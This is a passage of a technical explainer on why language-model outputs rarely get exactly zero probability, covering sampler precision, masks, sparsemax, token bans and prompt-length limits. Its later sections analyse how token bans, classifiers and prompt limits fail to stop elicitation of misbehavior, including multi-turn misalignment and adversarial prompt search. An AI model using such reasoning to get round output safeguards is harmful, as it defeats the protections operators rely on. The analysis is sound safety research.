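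An older method, inverse-CDF sampling, lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a number u and returns the token whose segment contains u. Whether it can return a rare token depends on that token's position in the vocabulary.

Suppose the running total of probabilities is 0.6 when the sampler reaches a token with probability 10⁻⁹. Float32 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so 0.6 + 10⁻⁹ rounds back to 0.6. The token's interval then has length zero, and the sampler never returns it. If the token came first in the vocabulary, float32 could represent its interval from 0 to 10⁻⁹, but u is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, and the only such multiple in that interval is 0. The sampler would return the token either never or about 60 times too often, depending on how it treats u = 0.

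An exponential race divides each token's probability by a random number from an exponential distribution and picks the token with the largest result. If the software computes that random number as −log u, the method is the Gumbel-max trick without the outer logarithm, as Zheng and colleagues note. It then has the same ceiling on how much randomness can favor a token. Other ways of generating exponential numbers can produce smaller values, and so a lower floor on the probabilities that can be sampled.

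vLLM uses several methods:

- On Nvidia chips, it uses an exponential race when there is no top-k or top-p setting.
- With either setting, it normally switches to a library called FlashInfer, which uses rejection sampling, meaning that it draws a token and tries again if the token isn't allowed.
- If a request comes with its own random seed, vLLM goes back to the exponential race.
- On most ordinary processors, it uses the Gumbel-max trick.

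According to the source code's comments, the FlashInfer sampler and the exponential race are statistically equivalent. That is reasonable for tokens likely enough to appear in practice, but the two may not have the same floor at probabilities near one in a billion.

vLLM also has an option for 64-bit noise, which is off by default. With a 64-bit number u, the largest Gumbel value is 36.74, and the same calculation as before puts the floor at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the top token's probability. The softmax can stay in float32, because a gap of 40 is still far from underflow.

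The random seed also limits which probabilities are possible. On ordinary processors, vLLM's default path picks one of 2³¹ seeds for each draw, and the seed determines all the noise in that draw. Every token's actual probability is therefore a multiple of 2⁻³¹, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If a token's softmax probability is 10⁻¹², its actual probability is either zero or several hundred times too high.

The same argument applies to whole answers. If all the random numbers for an answer come from one 64-bit seed, a prompt has at most 2⁶⁴ possible outputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. There are about 10⁹⁴⁰ strings of 200 tokens, so nearly all of them are impossible after that prompt, even if the softmax gives them all a positive probability. This limit hardly changes how often a type of behavior occurs. If one answer in a million is rude, about one seed in a million should give a rude answer.

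### When the noise ceiling changed published results

Few people would notice if a token that should appear once in a billion draws never appeared, but Zheng and colleagues found a case where the missing draws had a visible effect.

They studied masked diffusion models, which start with every position masked and replace the masks with tokens over many steps. At each step, the sampler draws either a token or the option to stay masked for each masked position. Earlier papers had reported that, with enough steps, these models beat ordinary language models on generative perplexity, which measures how well another model predicts the generated text. A low value can mean that the text is good, but also that it is repetitive. At 50,000 steps, one model produced passages made up mostly of the word "lane".

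Zheng and colleagues traced the problem to 32-bit noise by changing only the sampling code. They generated eight samples with each version of the code, using 2,048 steps.

| Noise | Generative perplexity | Entropy of the tokens in a text |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit, cut off at the 32-bit maximum | 28.64 | 5.12 |

The third version uses 64-bit numbers but caps the noise at its 32-bit maximum, and the low diversity comes back. This shows that the cap causes the low diversity, not some other difference between the formats. Capping the noise makes likely tokens more likely relative to unlikely ones, which is why Zheng and colleagues say that it lowers the effective temperature. With uncapped 64-bit sampling, the masked diffusion models had a generative perplexity of around 100, against less than 40 for comparable ordinary models, so their apparent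 advantage disappeared.

These models are affected because they split each choice over thousands of draws. With 2,048 steps, a position has about a 1 in 2,048 chance of being filled in the first step. A token that should fill it 0.01% of the time therefore has a chance of only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ in that step, and the ceiling removes about 70% of that chance. An ordinary language model makes one draw per position, so a token with a probability of 0.01% loses less than 0.1% of that probability. Accordingly, Zheng and colleagues found no notable problem at 32 bits when either kind of model wrote one token at a time.

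They recommend 64-bit sampling. They also designed a sampler for masked diffusion models that avoids most of the draws. It randomly selects the time when the next position will be filled, then draws a token only for that position.

### Samplers that return impossible tokens

Numerical errors can also work the other way and produce a token whose probability is exactly zero.

Inverse-CDF sampling is particularly prone to returning tokens with probability 0. Suppose the code returns the first token at which the running total of the probabilities is at least u, a random number between 0 and 1. If u is 0 and the first token in the vocabulary has probability 0, the code returns that token. Rounding may also leave the final total at 0.9999998. If u is then 0.9999999, no token qualifies, and code that falls back on the last token will return it whatever its probability.

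PyTorch, the library on which most language model software runs, has had several faults of this general kind in its multinomial sampler:

- Developers once asked for three different tokens when only one of four had a positive probability. The sampler returned the first token, which had probability zero, once it ran out of valid ones. The change described in PyTorch's *Multinomial raise error (#12490)* makes it report an error instead.
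- A user reported in the forum thread *Bad behavior of `.multinomial()` function?* that a graphics chip returned masked tokens in 0.043% of 100,000 draws. This happened on two machines with an old version of PyTorch, but another user who ran the code couldn't reproduce it.
- PyTorch's *Fix multinomial CUDA misalignment and non-deterministic behavior (#55364)* describes running totals that sometimes went down from one token to the next, which shouldn't be possible when every probability is zero or more. The cause was that the chip adds up many parts of the list in parallel. Switching from float16 to float32 helped, but didn't fully prevent it.

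In another thread, *Torch.multinomial with generator is not determinstic under certain conditions*, a user found that the sampler sometimes returned the entry next to the expected one, such as 57,292 instead of 57,291. This happened with lists of more than 10,000 probabilities, and seemed worse when many were close to zero. Neighboring entries in a vocabulary can be unrelated, so an error of one place could replace a likely token with a forbidden one. The user suspected a rounding error but hadn't confirmed it.

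These reports show that a zero in the list of probabilities makes a token impossible only if the sampler is correct. If each draw had a 0.043% chance of returning a masked token, about 8% of 200-token answers would contain one. The reports concern particular versions and don't show that current samplers make the same mistakes.

### The same weights can give different probabilities

Even without a faulty sampler, a token's probability can change from one run to the next, because the computer may add the same numbers in a different order and get a different rounded result. In float32, adding 2⁻²⁴ to 1 gives 1, so adding it twice still gives 1. Adding the two copies of 2⁻²⁴ together first and then adding 1 gives about 1.00000012.

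A graphics chip splits a large sum into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the resulting small differences in the logits can change the chosen token when the top probabilities are close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which is about the probabilities themselves, cites earlier work in which float32 reduced these fluctuations compared with 16-bit formats but required more memory and computation.

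Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a common hypothesis that the variation comes from rounding combined with parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order. The number of requests a server processes together can also matter, since it can change how the chip divides up the sums. The lab's remedy is batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that give a request the same result whatever else the server is processing.

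A small error in a logit can't by itself turn a positive softmax probability into zero, unless the probability is already on the edge of underflow. An error of 0.1 changes a probability of 10⁻⁸ by about 10⁻⁹. With truncated sampling, however, a small error can set a token's probability to zero. Suppose tokens A and B have a total probability of 0.8999 and C, the next most likely token, has 0.06. Top-p 0.9 then keeps C. Rounding can vary with how busy the server is, and if it raises the total for A and B to 0.9001 on another run, top-p removes C.

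Greedy decoding has the same problem when two tokens are nearly tied. In theory it can reach only one output per prompt, but on real hardware it may reach several.

Computed probabilities can differ more between two programs than between two runs of one program. Developers who train a model with reinforcement learning usually generate its answers with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute the weight updates with a separate training engine. Both engines load the same weights but assign different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this mismatch to differences in low-level routines, the order of additions and numerical precision.

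*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learving via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference between the probabilities two engines give the same token is small, but that the maximum can reach 1.0 for extreme tokens, where one engine gives a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. The most likely token can also differ between engines. A claim that a model gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁶ is therefore incomplete without the software and number format used to compute it.

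*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes using float16 instead of bfloat16. It argues that reweighting the answers can correct the bias in the training updates, but that model weights tuned for the training engine may still be wrong for the engine that users get. Float16's greater precision brings the two engines closest together, but it underflows at a gap of 17, which makes it the worst format for storing tiny probabilities.

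*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other fixes, including a float32 output layer and batch-invariant kernels. In its experiments, how well a correction worked depended on the source of the mismatch. Reweighting can only change how much a sampled token counts, so it can't help with a token that the sampler never draws.

### A probability too small to store is not always a real zero

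A program that multiplies the probabilities of a string's tokens can get zero even when every token is likely. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the product rounds to zero at 150 tokens in float32 and at 1,075 in float64. In float32, a 200-token answer would then appear to have probability zero, even though the model can generate it. This doesn't affect generation, because the sampler draws one token at a time and doesn't use the product.

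Software avoids this false zero by adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The log-probability of the 200-token answer is 200 × log 0.5, or about −138.6, which any of these formats can store. vLLM reports the probability of a whole output as a cumulative log-probability.

It would defeat the purpose to compute the softmax first and take its logarithm afterwards, since the logarithm of an underflowed zero is minus infinity. *TwinTURBO* (2025) gives the standard formula that avoids this:

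log p(token i) = zᵢ − max(z) − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − max(z))

The exponentials now appear only inside a sum that is at least 1. A token with a gap of 150 gets a log-probability of −150 or slightly less, even though float32 would round its probability to zero.

A finite log-probability therefore doesn't prove that the sampler can draw the token. A log-probability gap of 150 is far too large for 32-bit or even 64-bit Gumbel noise to overcome. Truncation can also mislead users, because vLLM by default reports the raw log-probabilities from before top-k and top-p are applied. A user can see a value such as −4 for a token that truncation has excluded. On request, vLLM also returns the set of tokens that were still allowed at each step. This set shows which tokens truncation removed, but not which of the remaining tokens are too unlikely for the random draw to select.

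## Can a model be built so that unwanted outputs have exactly zero probability?

Developers can guarantee that unwanted outputs have exactly zero probability after every prompt if a program can recognize those outputs while the model is still writing them. This works for malformed database queries and forbidden tool calls, but not for rudeness or dangerous advice, because nobody knows how to write a program that recognizes these reliably.

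Truncation and rounding don't help much with this, because they remove improbable tokens, not the ones a developer wants to exclude.

### Replacing the softmax

There are other ways to turn logits into probabilities. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a function called sparsemax that can return exact zeros. It treats the logits of K tokens as a point z in K-dimensional space. The possible probability distributions (lists of K numbers that are zero or more and sum to 1) form a flat shape in that space called the simplex, which is a triangle when K is 3. Sparsemax projects z onto the simplex, which means that it returns the closest point p:

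sparsemax(z) = the p in the simplex that minimizes ‖p − z‖²

The closest point often lies on an edge or corner of the simplex, where some probabilities are zero.

Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold t from every logit and replaces negative results with zero, choosing t so that the results sum to 1. Suppose three tokens have logits 1.2, 0.8 and 0. If all three kept some probability, t would be (1.2 + 0.8 + 0 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, and the third token would get a negative probability. Its probability is therefore set to zero, and t is calculated from the other two tokens as (1.2 + 0.8 − 1)/2 = 0.5, which gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

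| Logit | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.507 | 0.620 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.340 | 0.345 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.153 | 0.035 | 0 |

The middle column uses entmax, a family of functions introduced in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Peters, Niculae and Martins, 2019). A parameter α selects the function. Softmax has α = 1, sparsemax has α = 2, and every function with α above 1 can produce zeros. With α = 1.5, the third token keeps a little probability here, but it would get exactly 0 if its logit were −0.5.

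Each function in the family picks the distribution that maximizes the average logit plus a measure of how spread out the distribution is. For softmax, that measure is Shannon entropy, whose slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains that this keeps softmax's probabilities above zero. A small enough increase from zero always adds more to the entropy than it takes from the average logit. For α above 1, the slope is finite, so a token with a low enough logit gets zero probability.

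Peters and colleagues used entmax in a model that inflects words. For the past participle of "draw", the model gave nonzero probability to exactly three strings and zero to all others. The incorrect "drawed" got 66.4% and the correct "drawn" got 32.2%.

Developers can't train such a model with the usual loss, which is infinite whenever the correct token has probability zero. Martins and Astudillo designed a replacement that stays finite and still raises the correct token's logit when that token has probability zero. *Sparse Text Generation* (Martins, Marinho and Martins, 2020) used the entmax version of this loss to train language models that learn from data how many tokens to exclude in each context. In the paper's experiments, people found the resulting stories more engaging and coherent than those from other sampling methods.

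Learned zeros can also prevent a translation model from giving an empty translation a higher probability than the translation it returns. *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) reports that this error happened for 29.8% of English-to-German examples with softmax, but only 0.03% with sparsemax.

However, a developer can't choose which outputs these functions exclude. That depends on the training data and the context, and a prompt that raises a token's logit above the threshold makes the token possible again. The loss also stops lowering a wrong token's logit once the token's probability reaches zero, so the logit may stay just below the threshold.

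### Masks and grammars

A developer can use a mask to choose which tokens get zero probability. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the mask as a list with a 1 for each permitted token and a 0 for each forbidden one. The decoder multiplies the softmax probabilities by this list and rescales the results to sum to 1. Setting the forbidden logits to minus infinity before the softmax has the same effect, because exp(−∞) is 0. For a yes/no question, the mask can permit only the tokens for "yes" and "no".

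Unlike truncation, a mask can exclude a token even if the model assigns it a probability of 0.99. So no prompt can make the model output a forbidden token, as long as the user can't change the rule that sets the mask.

In grammar-constrained decoding, the mask changes at every step. The developer writes a formal grammar that defines the valid outputs, and a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that could come next, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) explains. If the only valid outputs are "light on" and "light off", the parser returns only "n", "f" and "ff" after "light o".

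If the sampler is correct, every finished output then fits the grammar, whatever the weights or the prompt. A length limit can still cut an output off before it is complete. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the serving programs vLLM and SGLang both offer this kind of decoding.

### The cost of a mask

A mask makes some valid outputs far too likely. Özgü and colleagues show this with a model that writes five binary digits at random, so each of the 32 strings has probability 1/32. The grammar accepts only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Ideally, each of these 17 strings would have probability 1/17.

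Both first digits are valid under the mask, so the model still starts with 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask forces the other four digits to be 0. The string 00000 therefore has a probability of 1/2, while each of the other valid strings stays at 1/32. The mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to reach one from there.

At each step, masking divides a string's probability by the total probability of the permitted tokens. For 00000, that total is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at the other four, so its probability rises from 1/32 to 1/2. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the accumulated distortion a "projection tax", which is large when the model puts little probability on the permitted tokens.

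Suppose a model answers a question with "I can't tell" 98% of the time, "yes" 1.5% and "no" 0.5%. If a mask permits only "yes" and "no", the model answers "yes" 75% of the time. Similarly, a grammar that permits only tool calls prevents a model from refusing, which can make a harmful call more likely.

Rejection sampling avoids the distortion by drawing complete outputs from the unmasked model until one is valid, but it is slow when valid outputs are rare. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla et al., 2024) describes this tradeoff across existing methods for rejecting undesired outputs, which either need excessive computation or severely distort the distribution.

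Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid output, then use these estimates to adjust the probabilities. On average, their best versions reduced the distortion by a factor of four to five compared with plain masking and took at most 25% longer. An existing method that corrects the probabilities through repeated sampling was up to 20 times slower than masking.

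### Why banning a token rarely bans a behavior

Suppose an operator bans the token "hell" to stop a chatbot from writing that word. As in the earlier example, "seashells" contains that token, so the ban blocks the usual way to write a harmless word. Common words often have a separate token that includes the space before them, so the ban may not cover the ordinary use of "hell". The model could also still write it as "he" followed by "ll".

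*Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that the number of ways to split a text into tokens grows exponentially with the text's length. The standard split normally has nearly all of the text's probability, according to *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024). Banning a token in the standard split changes this. If the banned token had a probability of 0.99 and the first token of another split had 0.001, rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 raises the 0.001 to 0.1, and the model may then complete the word about one time in ten.

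An operator can close this gap by checking characters instead of tokens. The decoder tracks the visible text and masks any token that would complete the forbidden word. This gives the exact string a probability of zero under every tokenization.

A model that gives a word zero probability can still express its meaning with a synonym, another language, a deliberate misspelling or a code in which the first letters of the lines spell the word. Banning all of these would require a list of every way to express the idea.

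Meaning can also depend on what comes later. "The two chemicals are safe to mix" is dangerous advice if it is false and the answer ends there, but not if the next sentence is "That is a common and deadly mistake." A mask has to act before that next sentence is written. If it removes only tokens that rule out every acceptable answer, it will remove almost nothing, because nearly any opening can still lead to one, and removing more would also block acceptable answers.

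Blocking only the tokens that would complete an insult also causes problems. A mask against insults has to allow "You are an id", because the next tokens could complete "ideal". It then has to block the tokens that would complete "idiot", so a sentence the model began as an insult has to end with some other word.

### Removing only the odd tokenizations

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* assigns zero probability to every token sequence that the tokenizer would never produce, which a program can check exactly. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", so the sequence "Th", "ing" can't occur in the training data, however large it is. The paper calls such sequences noncanonical and treats their positive probability under softmax as a wasteful error.

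The simplest fix is to mask any candidate token that would make the sequence noncanonical. The software can check this by adding the candidate to the tokens so far, turning them back into text, and tokenizing that text again to see whether the result is the same. The paper also gives a faster test. Since real training text contains no noncanonical sequences, the paper proves that this mask never makes the model a worse fit to the true distribution of token sequences.

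For Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text, the mask reduced the average loss only slightly, from 248.2 to 245.8 bits per text. The ideal correction, which keeps only canonical outputs and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, reduced it to 246.8. By the paper's formula, that 1.4-bit reduction means that only about 38% of the model's complete outputs were canonical. This share can be low even if each odd split is unlikely, because a single one anywhere in a long output makes the output noncanonical.

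The paper also builds the mask into the model and trains the model further, so the weights no longer have to encode which splits are canonical. This reduced the loss a little more than the same training without the mask.

These methods give zero probability to the vast majority of token sequences, but the model can still write any text, including insults, because every text keeps its one canonical sequence.

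### Some sets of outputs are too hard to match

Even if a program can easily check a finished output, building that check into the choice of each token may be impractical. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves this for outputs that consist of a logic puzzle followed by a solution.

The puzzle is a formula with true/false variables, such as "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)". A solution assigns 1 (true) or 0 (false) to each variable so that the formula is true. Here, 1101 is a solution, with the digits giving A, B, C and D in order. Checking a solution is quick, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one for every formula, or even determines whether one exists.

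Suppose a model gives positive probability to exactly the strings in which a correct solution follows the formula. For any formula F, we can build a new formula with one extra variable at the front. The new formula is true if all the variables are 0, or if the extra variable is 1 and the others solve F. It always has a solution that starts with 0, but it has one that starts with 1 only if F has a solution. The model must therefore give "1" a positive probability right after the new formula exactly when F has a solution. Computing that probability would decide whether F can be solved, a problem believed to be intractable in general.

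Lin and colleagues conclude that no compact autoregressive model has this support. "Autoregressive" means that the model computes the probability of one token at a time, and "compact" means that its size and computing time grow at most polynomially with the length of the text. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. Roughly, this means no compact program can solve all such puzzles, even after unlimited preparation, so more training data wouldn't help.

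A softmax model gives every string nonzero probability, so it never wrongly excludes a valid one. But Lin and colleagues also prove that for some sets of valid strings, any compact autoregressive model that gives them all nonzero probability must give some invalid string at least as much probability as a valid one. A probability threshold on such a model therefore can't separate valid strings from invalid ones.

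*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, there is an efficient model and an efficient test for which no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly the first model's outputs that pass the test.

These theorems concern the difficulty of excluding every invalid output while keeping every valid one. Excluding the invalid outputs is easy if valid ones can be lost too, because a program that always writes "I can't help with that" gives every other output a probability of zero. The theorems also concern the worst case, and Lin and colleagues don't know whether the difficulty arises for most easily checked sets. It doesn't arise for ordinary programming grammars, because a parser can quickly determine whether a partial text still has a valid completion.

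A model can also avoid the limit by giving up one of its convenient properties. For example, it could first choose a solution in hidden text and then write a formula which that solution satisfies. Lin and colleagues show that allowing such hidden text greatly extends the possible supports. But it doesn't make the puzzle any easier when the user supplies the formula.

### Where exact exclusion is worth using

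Exact exclusion is most useful when a model chooses from a short list of actions. Suppose an agent can call tools named "search", "read_file" and "delete_file". If the operator removes "delete_file" from the grammar, no prompt can make the agent call it. Banning the string is enough here because the unwanted behavior is a specific string. Exact exclusion is also useful for structured output, because even a minor syntax error can make the program that receives the output fail, as Özgü and colleagues note.

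The guarantee covers only the call itself, and the agent may be able to get the same effect with other tools. If it has a "write_file" tool, it can replace a file's contents with nothing. If it has a tool that runs any command, it can delete the file directly, because the command is free text. The operator then has to restrict the permitted commands as well, or block deletion outside the model.

Open-ended text generation has no short list of outputs to choose from. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) notes that entmax can often concentrate all the probability on a few outputs when a task has one correct answer, but not for open-ended tasks like translation. An operator can instead run a classifier on each finished answer and reject those it flags as harmful. This gives flagged answers zero probability, but any harmful answers the classifier misses, even if only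 one in a thousand, are still possible, and a user can search for prompts that produce them.

These zeros also depend on the software that runs the model. Someone who downloads the weights can turn off a mask, or apply softmax to the logits of a model trained with sparsemax, and every token will then have a positive probability.

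## What does a maximum prompt length rule out?

With a maximum prompt length, greedy decoding can't produce most outputs that are longer than the limit, because there are more long outputs than prompts. But almost all of the impossible outputs are strings of random tokens, so the limit rarely stops a user from eliciting a behavior.

### More outputs than prompts

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens and a prompt can be one, two or three tokens long. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible prompts. Greedy decoding returns one output per prompt, so it can reach at most 14 outputs. There are 32 possible five-token outputs, so at least 18 of them are unreachable whatever the weights are.

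There are |V| + |V|² + … + |V|ⁿ prompts of at most n tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size. When |V| is large, the last term makes up nearly the whole sum, so there are about |V|ⁿ prompts. There are |V|ᵐ outputs of m tokens. If m is larger than n, greedy decoding can reach at most about one in |V|^(m−n) of them.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of at most 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts. Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, so it can produce at most about one in 10⁵⁰⁰ of the 10⁵⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs of 1,100 tokens.

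This holds for any program that returns one output per input, so training can't change it. It doesn't identify which outputs are unreachable, and it doesn't rule out any output that is no longer than the longest allowed prompt. A program that repeats its prompt can produce every string of up to n tokens, and chatbots can do much the same with short texts. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows ChatGPT repeating a passage of original prose verbatim when told to.

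The prompt and the output often share one context window. In a window of K tokens, an output of m tokens leaves K − m for the prompt, so the counting argument only matters for outputs that fill more than half the window.

The argument extends to sampling. After any one prompt, at most 1/θ outputs can have a probability of θ or more, so at most about |V|ⁿ/θ outputs can reach that probability after some allowed prompt. In the example with 1,100-token outputs, a θ of one in a million raises the maximum reachable share from one in 10⁵⁰⁰ to one in 10⁴⁹⁴. Under the full softmax, every other output has a positive probability below one in a million after every allowed prompt.

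The bound is stricter when one prompt has to work for many questions, because the bound then depends on the total length of the answers. If 100 questions each need a 50-token answer, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and a shared prompt of up to 1,000 tokens can produce at most one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. For certain sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible set of answers if the prompt's length can grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. They count a prompt as successful if it makes the answers probable enough, so their result also covers sampling.

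Even prompts made of arbitrary vectors, which need not correspond to text, can reach only finitely many outputs on a real computer. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) assume that each of the d numbers in a vector lies between −r and r, and that replacing a number with another in the same interval of width ε doesn't change the transformer's output. Greedy decoding can then reach at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) outputs from prompts of m vectors.

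If each vector has 4,096 numbers, each with 65,536 distinguishable values, this bound allows up to about 3,900 output tokens per prompt vector. Meyer and colleagues report that their bound came within a factor of ten of what they observed. For text prompts, counting the possible prompts gives a far lower limit of about one output token per prompt token.

Meyer and colleagues also write that no inference strategy can make a model generate the outputs their argument excludes. This is too strong, because they show only that such an output can't have a probability above 50% under sampling. If it did, each of its tokens would have a conditional probability above 50%, and greedy decoding would choose them all. Sampling from the full softmax could still produce the output with a lower probability.

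### Almost everything excluded is noise

Ordinary texts are a tiny share of all strings. If a model has a perplexity of 10 on ordinary text, each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones, so there are roughly 10ᵐ ordinary texts of m tokens. That gives about 10¹¹⁰⁰ texts of 1,100 tokens, far fewer than the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. Ordinary texts outnumber prompts only above about 5,000 tokens, five times the maximum prompt length, so counting alone can't rule out any shorter ordinary text.

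That comparison doesn't prove that every ordinary text has a prompt, and it counts gibberish prompts. If users wrote only ordinary text, there would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, too few for each ordinary text of 1,100 tokens to have its own.

Behaviors are even harder to exclude by counting, because a prompt only has to elicit one of the many strings that show the behavior. Counting could prove that some behavior is unreachable only if there were more behaviors than prompts and no output showed two of them. That would require about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ behaviors, far more than anyone is worried about.

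The main exception is an exact random string, such as a 1,100-token secret key. The counting argument shows that nearly all such keys are unreachable under greedy decoding with prompts of 1,000 tokens, but it doesn't show which ones. A very short prompt may be enough to elicit a key that appeared many times in the training data.

### The shortest prompt for a given text

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measures how short a prompt can be and still elicit a given text. Its adversarial compression ratio is the number of tokens in the text divided by the number in the shortest prompt that makes greedy decoding produce the text exactly. The paper counts a text from the training data as memorized if its ratio is above 1, because the prompt is then too short to contain the text and the weights must supply the rest.

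*Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, compares this measure to Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a string. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves because there are too few short programs, and most long outputs have no short prompt for the same reason.

Schwarzschild and colleagues search for the shortest prompt with greedy coordinate gradient, the method that Bhargava and colleagues used to make unlikely tokens the greedy choice. They start with five random tokens. If the search finds a prompt that works, they try again with one token fewer, and if it fails, they add five more tokens. The search can miss a shorter prompt, so it gives only an upper bound on the shortest prompt's length.

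They tested models from the Pythia family on four kinds of text:

- For 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens, they never found a prompt shorter than the string.
- They never found one for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training either.
- For famous quotes, they found a shorter prompt for almost half when they used Pythia-1.4B.
- For sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data, they found shorter prompts for some, often sentences that appear many times on the Internet.

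The result for random strings follows almost entirely from counting, so it is little evidence about the models or the search. With a vocabulary of 50,000, at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain no such string.

Counting doesn't explain the result for news sentences, because they are much more predictable than random strings. At a perplexity of 10, there are about 10²⁰ ordinary sentences of 20 tokens. That is fewer than the number of five-token prompts, so counting doesn't rule out a five-token prompt for each sentence.

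Cooper and colleagues did find a shorter prompt for an unseen sentence. They first used the method to make Llama 2 13B produce hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." They then did the same with a statement of similar length that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. A short prompt alone therefore doesn't prove memorization, and a prompt limit may exclude even less than the Associated Press results suggest.

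A short prompt can also elicit a long output if the output follows a simple rule. For example, Schwarzschild and colleagues note that "count from 1 to 1000" can make a chatbot write out all the numbers. They consider such prompts a gray area for their definition, which they designed for creative works.

They also write that their search method can elicit any output, but their random strings had at most 17 tokens. Finding a suitable prompt can be extremely hard in the worst case. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt within a given length limit makes a transformer give a chosen answer under greedy decoding. Their proof uses transformers constructed so that finding the prompt means solving a logic puzzle. Prompts for ordinary models may be much easier to find, as the successes with famous quotes suggest.

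### Theorems about ever-longer prompts

Some theorems show what happens as prompts grow arbitrarily long. Such a theorem proves nothing about a chatbot with a maximum prompt length unless it also gives the required prompt length.

In the earlier example, the log-odds of the ill-behaved part of a model start at −24. If the first sentence of a prompt adds 1, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, the total grows without limit, so a long enough prompt can bring the weight of the ill-behaved part as close to 1 as we like. But reaching even odds takes about 15 billion sentences. A prompt of 6,400 sentences raises the log-odds only to about −14.7, which gives the ill-behaved part a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

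Wolf and colleagues do give a prompt length, which depends on the initial weight α of the ill-behaved part and the amount of evidence β in each sentence. For Llama 2, the estimated length is a few sentences. Wolf and colleagues define their distributions over texts of any length for simplicity, but note that the context window could be used as the maximum.

Current context windows hold far more than a few sentences. GPT-6 Astra's context window is presumably at least as large as its maximum output of 128,000 tokens. At 20 tokens per sentence, that is room for 6,400 sentences. With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, Wolf and colleagues' formula gives the smallest α for which a sufficient prompt is guaranteed to fit within various limits:

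| Prompt limit | Sentences | Smallest α covered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 2.5 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 200 tokens | 10 | 10⁻⁴² |
| 1,024 tokens (GPT-2's window) | 51 | 10⁻²²¹ |
| 128,000 tokens | 6,400 | 10⁻²⁷⁷⁹³ |

The window matters more if each sentence supplies little evidence. In the earlier example with β = 0.01, the guaranteed length of about 2,800 sentences comes to about 56,000 tokens, which fits in a window of 128,000 tokens but not in GPT-2's.

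Wolf and colleagues write that limited prompt lengths "may serve as guardrails in theory", because it takes a longer prompt to make a better-aligned model misbehave. Judging by the table, a limit would have to be very short to help. An operator could cap messages at 50 tokens, for instance, but that would also prevent users from pasting in a document or describing a complicated problem.

Even then, the theorem wouldn't prove that the limit protects the model, because it gives upper bounds on the prompt length needed, and a shorter prompt might also work. A proof of protection needs a maximum on how much evidence any one token can supply. If the log-odds start at −24 and no token can add more than 0.1, no prompt of fewer than 240 tokens can reach even odds. The estimates by Wolf and colleagues don't provide such a maximum because they are averages over typical prompts, and an attacker can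 search for a prompt that is far more effective than average.

A limit on each message is also weaker than a limit on the whole conversation, because the user can send several messages. Wolf and colleagues prove that a user can still misalign the model this way, under stronger assumptions. The user needs more text because the model's polite replies stay in the context as evidence for the well-behaved part. By their estimates, the user has to write roughly 1.5 to 3 sentences to outweigh each sentence of the model's replies. If a product's message limit is too short for that, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the user can succeed, but the user might get around the limit by asking for one-word replies.

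### Do different prompts stay different inside the model?

The counting argument treats all prompts as different, but a transformer turns each prompt into vectors and computes the next-token probabilities from only the last vector. Two prompts with exactly the same last vector therefore have the same next-token probabilities.

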